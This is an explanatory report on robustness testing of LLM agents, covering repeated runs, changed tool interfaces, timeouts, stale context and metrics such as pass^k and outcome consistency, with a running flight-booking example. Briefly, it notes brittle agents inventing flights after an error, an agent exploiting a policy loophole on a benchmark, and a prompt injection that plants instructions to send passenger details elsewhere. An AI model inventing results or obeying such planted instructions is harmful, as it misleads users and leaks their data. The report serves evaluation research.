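# Robustness testing for LLM agents: repeated runs, changed interfaces, failed API calls and outdated context

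## What a robustness test of an agent compares

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops or runs out of steps. Companies use agents to change flight bookings, repair code and fill in web forms, often with nobody watching each step. Robustness testing measures how much of its success rate an agent keeps when something changes that should not affect the outcome. The usual score for an agent comes from one attempt at each task in a fixed environment, so it gives little indication of whether the agent would succeed again on another day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had improved only a little.

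### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday. The agent has three tools: search_flights, hold_flight and confirm_booking. Their names come from a simulated travel desk built for testing in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025). The model cannot run the tools itself. A program called the scaffold sends it the request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments (here two cities and a date). The scaffold runs the call and returns the result, which researchers call the observation. The observation joins the earlier text in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can use for its next output. The model then replies again, and the cycle repeats.

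A run might take nine steps. At step 1, the agent searches with a wrong airport code and gets no results. At step 2, it finds flight A at $212 and flight B at $230. In steps 3 to 7, it checks other departure times and Chicago's second airport. At step 8, it holds a seat on flight A, and at step 9 it confirms the booking and reports back to the user. The trajectory is the full record of the run's model output, tool calls and results, in order.

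A robustness test evaluates the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A scaffold that automatically retries failed calls can make a mediocre model look robust. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and warn that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles.

### Where the variation enters

An agent may take a different path when it repeats the same booking with nothing changed. It may get the airport code right the first time, or hold a seat on flight B before looking at the other departures. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time.

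If the airline redesigns its booking form, an agent that works through a browser may find the confirm button further down the page with a new label. For an agent that calls an API (an interface meant for programs), the equivalent change is a renamed or reordered field. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a flight database lists the departure first on Monday, but after an update on Tuesday it lists the carrier first and writes its dates in another format. The flights are the same, but an agent that relied on a field's position in the list will misread the data.

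The search call can also time out, so the agent gets an error message instead of a list of flights. Retrying would probably solve the problem, but a brittle agent may mistake the error for a search result and report that no flights exist, or make up flights.

The last kind of variation, outdated context, produces no error. Flight A cost $212 at step 2. That price is still in the context window at step 9, but flight A now costs $268 and flight B is cheaper. If the agent does not check again, it relies on the old price and buys the wrong ticket. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, class trust in stale memory, skipped validation and endless retries as failures of the loop, which can occur even when each output looks plausible.

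### Two conditions and one correct outcome

A tester first runs the agent in the unaltered setting, called the nominal condition, then makes one controlled change, called a perturbation, and runs the same tasks again. The correct outcome and the check for success stay the same. Repeated runs are an exception because they compare the nominal condition with itself. The tester changes only one thing at a time because if a booking form has moved and the search has also timed out, a failed booking doesn't show which change caused the failure.

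In Gupta's formal version, a task consists of a description *d*, an initial state *S₀*, a set of tools *T* and a verifier *v*. A run turns *S₀* into a final state *S_f* and succeeds if *v(S_f, S₀)* = 1. The same check can be used when the wording of the request, the layout of a page or the number of steps changes, because *v* doesn't refer to any of them. In the travel tasks, the verifier looks up the reservation and checks that its status is "confirmed" and that it has the right passenger.

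This is an end-state check. Anthropic explains the need for it with a similar booking example: the agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the run counts as a success only if the reservation exists in the database. *WebArena*, a benchmark of browser tasks, applies the same rule to shopping by checking that the order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise calls the evaluation of text output inadequate for agents that book flights or manipulate web pages. End-state checks matter even more under perturbation, because after a timeout the agent's own account of what it did is the least trustworthy part of the record.

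End-state checks can also be wrong, mostly because of errors in the answer key. On a flight-booking task in *τ²-bench*, a simulated customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the older *τ-bench* because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was markedly higher on the clean subset, but robustness was not reliably higher. This may be because a task that no agent can pass scores zero in both conditions, so removing it does not change the ratio of the two accuracies.

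Keeping the correct outcome the same in both conditions can take some care. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed a tool's parameter from reservation_id to reservationId, their software translated the new name back before it executed the call, so the underlying database never changed. This is harder with the stale fare, because if flight A becomes more expensive than flight B halfway through the run, the correct flight changes too. One solution is to make flight B the cheapest from the start in the nominal runs. Flight B is then correct in both conditions, and the only difference is the list of fares that step 2 returned.

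Both the original and the changed conditions also need repeated runs. Suppose an agent books correctly 90% of the time with either the old or the new booking form. If it attempts 100 tasks once with each form, it will, by chance, pass about nine tasks with the old form that it fails with the new one (100 × 0.9 × 0.1), and about nine will show the reverse. A tester who looked only at the first nine would wrongly blame the new form for those failures.

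### The robustness ratio

The basic measure divides accuracy under perturbation by nominal accuracy and caps the result at 1. In the notation of Rabanser and colleagues:

R = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc₀, 1)

A score of 1 means no measured loss. The division is meant to separate robustness from capability, so a weak agent whose performance doesn't drop can score as well as a strong one. It also discards information that a user may need. The first two agents below are invented; the third line uses Gupta's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from an earlier generation.

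| Agent | Nominal accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Ratio | Points lost | Failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 5 | 50, then 55 |
| Strong agent | 90% | 81% | 0.90 | 9 | 10, then 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% | 88.1% | 0.91 | 8.8 | 3.1, then 11.9 |

The weak and strong agents have the same ratio, but the weak agent's failures rise by a tenth while the strong agent's nearly double. Users of the weak agent are presumably checking every booking already, so the extra failures hurt those who saw the strong agent's 90 per cent success rate and stopped checking. Gupta reworded requests, adding irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, with 160 runs at each level of rewording. A seemingly mild ratio of 0.91 in that test means that failed runs rose from 5 to 19.

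A smaller problem is that the cap pulls the average ratio over many agents below 1 even when a redesign has no effect. Measured accuracy still varies between runs, so the uncapped ratio lands above 1 about as often as below it. The cap lowers every value above 1 to 1 and leaves the values below 1 unchanged. The ratio also varies more when baseline accuracy is low. An agent that solves 4 of 20 tasks and then fails one of those 4 drops to 0.75. And because the ratio compares averages, an agent that fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail still scores 1. Reporting both accuracies and the results for each task alongside the ratio addresses most of these problems.

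A high ratio may also mean that the perturbations were mild. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum under injected faults and under changed data formats and tool interfaces, whereas rewording the instructions separated the models much more. They caution that their perturbations cover only some of the shifts agents meet in practice. In their published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, which at the stated probabilities resolves about nine in ten injected faults before the model receives any error. This may help explain the high scores under faults. Such results support a claim about those perturbations at that strength, and little more. According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs evidence, a definition of failure and a statement of the operating conditions, and the evidence holds only while those conditions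 stay materially the same.

### What the method took from software testing

Comparing two runs that should agree is an older idea than language models. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, wanted to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is impractical to check that the answer is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance unchanged, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug. Chen and colleagues add that the path itself may differ between the two runs. Similarly, an agent under test may click elsewhere or search twice, as long as the same reservation exists at the end. Gupta calls the agent version an action metamorphic relation.

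The method's weakness is that it assumes the change left the task the same. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18 per cent. When the researchers inspected 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only around 62 per cent were real. In others, the rewording had accidentally changed the meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable. Checking the end state helps when answers are worded differently, but not when the change alters the task, as when a redesigned form hides a required field. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the method to reasoning agents, lists seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and an eighth that does not strictly preserve it. It labels the eighth a control condition and uses it as a stress test to expose failures under misleading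 but realistic input.

Tests with broken tools are modelled on fault injection, the practice of causing errors on purpose to see how a system copes, and its large-scale form, chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix ran a service called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours so that engineers would learn to build services that survived the loss. A timeout in a flight search is not fatal in itself, but the paper cites a study in which 92 per cent of catastrophic system failures came from mishandled non-fatal errors.

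To test whether viewers could do without the service that remembers where they stopped watching, Netflix engineers would make it fail for one small group of users, leave it working for a control group, and compare the number of video starts per second in each. They chose this measure because it reflects what users get from the system, regardless of what its processors and databases are doing. The end-state check likewise measures the result of an agent's run. Netflix's count varies slowly and predictably over a day, but an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a tester has to repeat runs to get a baseline.

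### Faults and attacks

All four kinds of variation are incidental, meaning that nobody arranged them to make the agent fail. For example, a booking page may change because the airline hired a new designer. In a prompt injection attack, by contrast, somebody plants hidden instructions on the page to make the agent send the passenger's details elsewhere. Similarly, a fare stored in the agent's memory can go out of date by itself, or an attacker can insert a false one.

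Incidental faults and deliberate attacks call for different measurements. Timeouts and interface redesigns occur at some rate, so an average over many of them estimates what a user will experience. An attacker looks for one input that works and then reuses it, so an average success rate is a poor measure of how well an agent withstands attacks. Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and incidental faults, and this report also excludes attacks.

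## Why repeated runs of the same agent differ

Two runs of the same flight-booking task can differ because the model samples words randomly, rounding in its arithmetic varies, or tools respond at different times. Some tests add a simulated user and an LLM judge, which can also vary between runs.

### Token sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting increases the probability of drawing unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

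Each token the model chooses joins the context and changes the probabilities of all later tokens. In a chatbot, this affects only the rest of the answer, but in an agent it also affects the tool calls. A different call returns a different observation, which can make two runs diverge further.

### Rounding and batching at temperature 0

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same input often gives different outputs because computers round numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running models, is so coarse that the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1.0 are added first, the sum rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 leaves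 it there. A model's output depends on a vast number of such sums, and the order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work on a graphics processor (GPU).

The errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case Yuan and colleagues recorded, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, which differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and number of requests processed together. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which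 has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

The same request sent twice to the same server can produce different outputs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab attributes this mainly to changing server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together in a batch. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. By contrast, in a test in the lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the lab's replacement routines, which are unaffected by batch size, remove the variation on a given device. They make matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and their results still depend on the type of GPU.

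In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on their own machine at temperature 0. They asked each model three clinical questions, with and without a fixed seed, and repeated each of the 12 combinations 20 times. Every combination gave 20 identical answers when the server handled one request at a time, but four of the 12 gave more than one answer when other requests ran alongside. The differences could be slight, as when three versions of an answer about an emergency patient recommended the same action in different words. A question that asked only for a number from a patient's notes always got the same answer.

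### What a seed can fix

A seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random generator that picks tokens. The same seed produces the same series of random numbers, so the software draws the same tokens as long as the probabilities also match. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect because the software doesn't draw tokens at random. At higher temperatures, once a rounding error changes one token, the same seed no longer guarantees the same output, because the random numbers that follow apply to different probabilities. Yuan and colleagues add that a change in the order of computation can also alter the series of random numbers.

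Customers of a hosted model don't choose which other requests share their batch, and often can't choose the hardware. Some reasoning models don't offer a temperature setting either, and Yagubyan (2026) left OpenAI's o1 out of the totals in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* for that reason. Rounding also affects reasoning models more, because they write more tokens and, as Yuan and colleagues found, their two most likely next tokens are often almost tied.

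Seeding the agent's model has no effect on the model that plays the user, the model that grades the run or the clock on a website. A seed is useful for reproducing a bug but poor for measuring reliability. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, five runs with one seed repeat a single draw. They don't show how the agent behaves on the other draws that users will get.

### Tools, simulated users and judges

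Tools can return different results at different times. A flight search that queries several airlines may put whichever airline replies first at the top, and a held seat may expire while the model is still writing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) name tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation but do not measure them separately. Other researchers exclude timing effects from their tests. Yagubyan's simulated tools always return the same output for the same input, and the clinical benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues used gives the agent a fixed clock. Yagubyan acknowledges that deterministic tools may make agents look more consistent than they would be with real ones.

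Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the customer. Like the agent, this model samples its words, so it may reveal a detail earlier in one run than in the next, or forget it. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work from images, with GPT-5.4 playing the user. A judge model found that the simulated user misbehaved in 30 of 258 scenarios when Claude 4.5 Opus was the agent, and in 72 when GLM 4.6V was. Across 18 sets of runs, the simulated user's success rate was correlated with the agent's (r = 0.81). Ma and colleagues attribute this to weak agents confusing the user, although a confused user could also make an agent fail.

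Removing the scenarios with failed users barely changed the ranking of the agents. GPT-5.4 with high thinking and KIMI 2.6 had tied at 41.5%, but without those scenarios they scored 45.8% and 41.3%. This gap is hard to interpret because each agent lost a different set of scenarios and the judge was bad at spotting user failures. In a sample of 100 trajectories, the judge flagged 21, and a human annotator confirmed only four of them.

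An LLM judge that grades the agent can give two verdicts on the same trajectory, again because of sampling and rounding. Repeating the judgement reveals this noise, but not whether the judge is consistently strict. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and 58.5% with a Qwen model. Such strictness has little effect on a comparison of agents if the same judge grades them all, since the rankings under three different judges correlated at 0.95 or above. It does distort the results if a tester changes the judge between the nominal and the perturbed condition.

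### Ten sweeps of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that needs neither a simulated user nor an LLM judge. In each of its 500 tasks, an agent must resolve an issue reported in a real software project, and automated unit tests determine whether the agent's code change works. The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the value its developers recommend. Running each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

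The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved in a sweep and the standard deviation across the ten sweeps, in points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
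| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. Most published scores come from a single sweep, so a team could report any score between its best and its worst. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two sweeps by the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A new model that scores 2 points higher than its predecessor may therefore be no better if each was tested in only one sweep.

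The range is a poor measure for comparing studies because it can widen but never narrow as a tester adds sweeps. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 1.7 standard deviations for three sweeps and 3.1 for ten. An agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would have an expected range of about 2.5 points over three sweeps and 4.6 points over ten. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, although a small number of sweeps gives only a rough estimate of it.

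Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two, though ten sweeps are too few to establish that any one of those rises is real. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so a team that tests at 0 and deploys at 1.0 would not be measuring the performance its customers get.

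Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where runs separate. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview's runs in nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 after the shared prompt. At temperature 0, the median was token 56. For Qwen3-32B, switching to temperature 0 moved the first difference from token 9 to token 32. Even the later positions are within roughly the first 1% of a trajectory.

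In one task, the agent had to make the Paginator class in Django, a Python framework for building websites, work with ordinary Python loops. The class splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens. They diverged at token 94, where the first run went on to propose searching for the Paginator class and the second to propose checking the Django source code. The first run assumed a file path and searched only that file. It then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more widely, found the right place and passed.

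A single pair of runs can't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. To test this, a researcher would have to restart many runs from each of the two wordings and compare their success rates. Early differences are far more common than different outcomes. With DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, about 47% of tasks failed in all five runs, 15.5% passed in all five, and about 37% had mixed results. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 1.5 points.

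### Same task, different actions

A pass or fail result gives little information about what the agent did. Yagubyan examined the tool calls, using ten simulated tools and 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and emailing them. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 trajectories. Since the tools were deterministic, the differences between runs came from the models.

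Tool sequence similarity compares the names of the tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of names into the other (the edit distance), divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1:

TSS = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer list

Suppose one run of the flight booking calls search, hold and confirm, and another calls search, search, hold and confirm. They differ by one insertion, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

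Argument consistency measures how similar the arguments in each call are between two runs. At each step, it is the number of argument values the two runs share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If the first searches agree on Boston and Friday but name different Chicago airports, they share two of four distinct values, for a score of 0.5. In the study, both measures are averages over all pairs of the ten runs.

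Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. In the half of cases with more similar tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that tool sequences can serve as an easily measured sign of reliability.

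Both conclusions need some caution. The scoring rules require certain tools, so skipping one both lowers the similarity score and makes the run count as wrong. Differences in arguments may look harmless because the tasks leave room for them, as with the phrasing of an email or the capitalization of a contact's name. Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps and suggests that monitoring those steps would catch most inconsistent runs. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so two steps make up most of a run.

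Bellibatlu and colleagues studied tool-call arguments that matter more, using MedAgentBench, in which an agent reads patients' records and orders tests, drugs and referrals through a simulated records system. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the same 50 tasks five times each at two temperatures. The researchers compared the orders the agents sent for the same patient. The table counts only tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one run.

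| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Medical code, value or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Average share of run pairs that disagreed | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B recorded a blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways. One run filed both numbers under the code for the upper (systolic) value, another filed 118 under the code for the lower (diastolic) value, and a third filed 77 under the diastolic code. Other runs sent the right order to the wrong address. The real record server rejected such a request when the researchers sent one, but the benchmark reports success to the agent for any order in a readable format.

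The benchmark often gave the same pass or fail result even when the agent's orders changed between runs, as in 22 of the 43 tasks in the last column. This happened 38 times across the study. In 36 of those cases the agent failed all five runs, and in the other two it passed all five and only the label beside a medical code differed. So the study shows weak agents failing in inconsistent ways, but it doesn't show any agent reliably passing a task while changing what it orders. Average pass rates were between 18% and 31%, and Bellibatlu and colleagues say that a frontier model might show none of this divergence.

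Adding runs can raise the share of tasks in which the orders differed at least once, but never lower it. The share of run pairs that disagree, in the table's last row, has no such built-in growth, so it is the better figure to compare with other studies.

### Agent noise and judge noise

Ma and colleagues measured the noise from rerunning the agent and the noise from the judge separately, and found both to be small. They ran two of their agents three times, with a fresh environment and simulated user each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 with high thinking and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. They then had the judge grade a fixed set of trajectories three times, which gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. They conclude that neither source of noise changed the ranking of the models.

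Scores varied by similar amounts between runs in MM-ToolSandBox and in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.21 points in one and 0.7 to 1.8 in the other. Their conclusions seem to conflict because they compared this variation with score differences of different sizes. The models in MM-ToolSandBox scored between 11.6% and 48.8%, so an error of about a point leaves most of their ranking intact. Bjarnason and colleagues were worried about claimed improvements of 2 or 3 points, which the same error can produce or hide.

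The evidence for the finding about ranks is also weak. The two repeated agents were the pair that had tied at 41.5%. On the fixed trajectories, the judge's scores ranged from 40.4% to 41.9% for KIMI 2.6 and from about 41.5% to 43.4% for GPT-5.4. Because these ranges overlap, a single round of judging could have put either model ahead.

Three repeats are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured value of 1.21 points from three repeats is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 7.6. With ten repeats, a measured value of 1.5 is compatible with a true value between 1.0 and 2.7. For example, the measured standard deviation for KIMI 2.6 was 0.70 for complete reruns and 0.79 for the judging alone, although complete reruns should vary at least as much because the judge has to grade each new trajectory. Both the agent and the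 simulated user started afresh in each rerun, so the reruns also can't show how much of the variation came from each.

Even an exact overall score would show little about how reliably an agent solves individual tasks, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out. If an agent's results on 100 of 500 tasks were as random as a coin toss, the standard deviation of its overall score would be only 1 point. Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the strongest configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had mixed results on about 27% of tasks over five runs, while its score varied by 1.1 points. Ma and colleagues report small standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and KIMI 2.6 but not how often the agents repeated a success on the same task, so users can't tell from these figures how likely a request that worked once is to work again.

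## Measuring variation between runs and choosing how many to make

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 and always fails the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 60%, but a company could learn which tasks agent A fails and give those to a person, while agent B might fail any task on any day. Rabanser and colleagues also compare two such agents with 60% accuracy, and consider the one with fixed failures much easier to manage. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run each task repeatedly and measure the results for each task separately.

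### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Agent A scores 60% on both, because repeating a task never changes its result.

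A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from c successes in m runs of each task:

pass@k = mean over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = mean over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. For example, with five runs and k = 2, there are ten pairs. If the agent solved the task in three of the runs, three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. One pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9.

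Using c/m in place of p would give 0.36 and 0.84 instead. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the pass@k estimator above, reports that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k. With five runs of each task, it would put agent B's pass^5 at 19% on average, when the true value is 8%. Raising the overall score to the fifth power is worse, because it gives 8% for both agents.

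Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with the customer-service benchmark *τ-bench*. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. (The paper labels the lower figure "pass@8", but that is the chance of at least one success in eight runs, which can't be lower than the chance of success in one.) If GPT-4o had solved every task with probability 0.61, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The 25% therefore suggests that it solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

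pass^k always falls or stays level as k rises, so a pass^8 from one study and a pass^5 from another are not comparable. It also describes repeats of the same task. A user who gives an agent five different tasks from the list has a 7% chance of five successes with agent A and an 8% chance with agent B. The difference between the agents matters to somebody who brings the same task back every week, or to a firm whose customers all bring the same few requests.

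Newer benchmarks often report the two measures together. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, gives pass@3 and pass^3 for task tiers labelled A-go, B-divert and C-stop. GPT-6 Astra had the same value for both measures on the C-stop tasks, so it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on A-go than on C-stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse, so an agent's consistency on one type of task is a poor guide to its consistency on another. Equal values may also mean that the agent never succeeded. On the B-divert tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

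### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of repeatability that doesn't reward an agent for being more capable. Their measure, outcome consistency, is the mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A scores 1. Agent B's true value is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

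With few runs, the estimate is too high on average because the results can agree by chance. Over five runs per task, as in Rabanser and colleagues' study, agent B would score about 0.23 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 instead of its true value of 0. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. Multiplying the second term by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of runs per task, removes the bias. The bias affects comparisons less when agents have equal numbers of runs, although it is still larger for the less consistent agent. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how an early preprint calculated the measure, so values quoted from that version may differ.

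An agent that fails every task on every run scores 1 on outcome consistency, so the score means little without pass@1. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, some models were more consistent on the harder questions, probably because they failed those questions on every run.

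### When a later success counts

pass@k comes from code generation. A model writes k programs, the tester's software runs each in isolation, and unit tests pick out any that work. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that this makes sense because a failed program leaves the problem as it was and the evaluator can choose the successful one afterwards. An agent that operates an application meets neither condition, since each attempt changes the application's state.

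Suppose agent B books flights, and every time it fails, it buys the wrong ticket. Its pass@5 is 99% because the benchmark restores the database before every run, so each attempt starts with no ticket. For a real passenger, a second attempt would start with a wrong ticket and a charge on the card. If the agent retried until it booked the right ticket, it would buy an average of two wrong tickets for every three right ones. Somebody would also have to notice each mistake, because the booking system doesn't mark a valid ticket to the wrong city as an error.

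pass@k suits work where a failed attempt is disposable and a reliable check exists. Comparing fares without buying is one example, and writing a code change in a sandbox is another. In the SWE-bench Verified study, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold rose from 34.4% on one attempt to 52.9% on at least one of five. A developer with good tests could collect most of that gain. One without them would have five patches and no easy way to tell which was right.

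The gain from retries depends on the scaffold as well as the model. With Devstral-2, five attempts added 12.7 points in the researchers' minimal scaffold (from 63.5% to 76.2%) but 24.9 points in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. A large gain means that many single attempts fail on tasks the agent can solve, which is a problem for users who can't retry. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming for business software, runs every task five times and reports the mean and pass^5. It leaves out pass@k because success after repeated retries doesn't match how its intended users work.

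### The spread of a single score

The success probabilities of the individual tasks determine how much the overall score moves between sweeps of a benchmark. A run of task i gives 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the tasks' results are independent, their variances add up. Dividing the total by the number of tasks N to get a score divides the variance by N²:

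Var(score) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Every pᵢ of agent A is 0 or 1, so each term of the variance is zero and its score is the same in every sweep. For agent B, the variance is 100 × 0.24 / 100² = 0.0024. The standard deviation of a single sweep's score is the square root of this, 0.049 or 4.9 percentage points, so about one sweep in three will fall outside the range from 55% to 65%.

Testers often use a shorter formula, the square root of s(1 − s)/N, where s is the overall score. It estimates how much the score would vary if the tester drew 100 new tasks from a large pool each time, rather than how much it varies between runs on the same tasks. The formula gives 4.9 points for both agents. Agent A never varies on any one task, but its score would still change from draw to draw because some sets would contain more tasks that it can solve.

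Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If τ² is the variance of the success probability across the pool of tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), then the mean score from N tasks with m runs each has this variance as an estimate for the whole pool:

Var(mean score) = (τ² + w/m) / N

Agent A's variance is entirely between tasks (τ² = 0.24, w = 0), while agent B's is entirely between runs of the same task (τ² = 0, w = 0.24). With one run per task, both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Ten runs per task reduce agent B's to 1.5 points and leave agent A's at 4.9. More runs can make the score on a fixed benchmark as precise as the tester wants, but they give no information about tasks outside it. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes tasks are drawn independently,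 and that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative selection.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses the same split as a proportion. It is the between-task variance divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. Agent A has an ICC of 1 and agent B has an ICC of 0.

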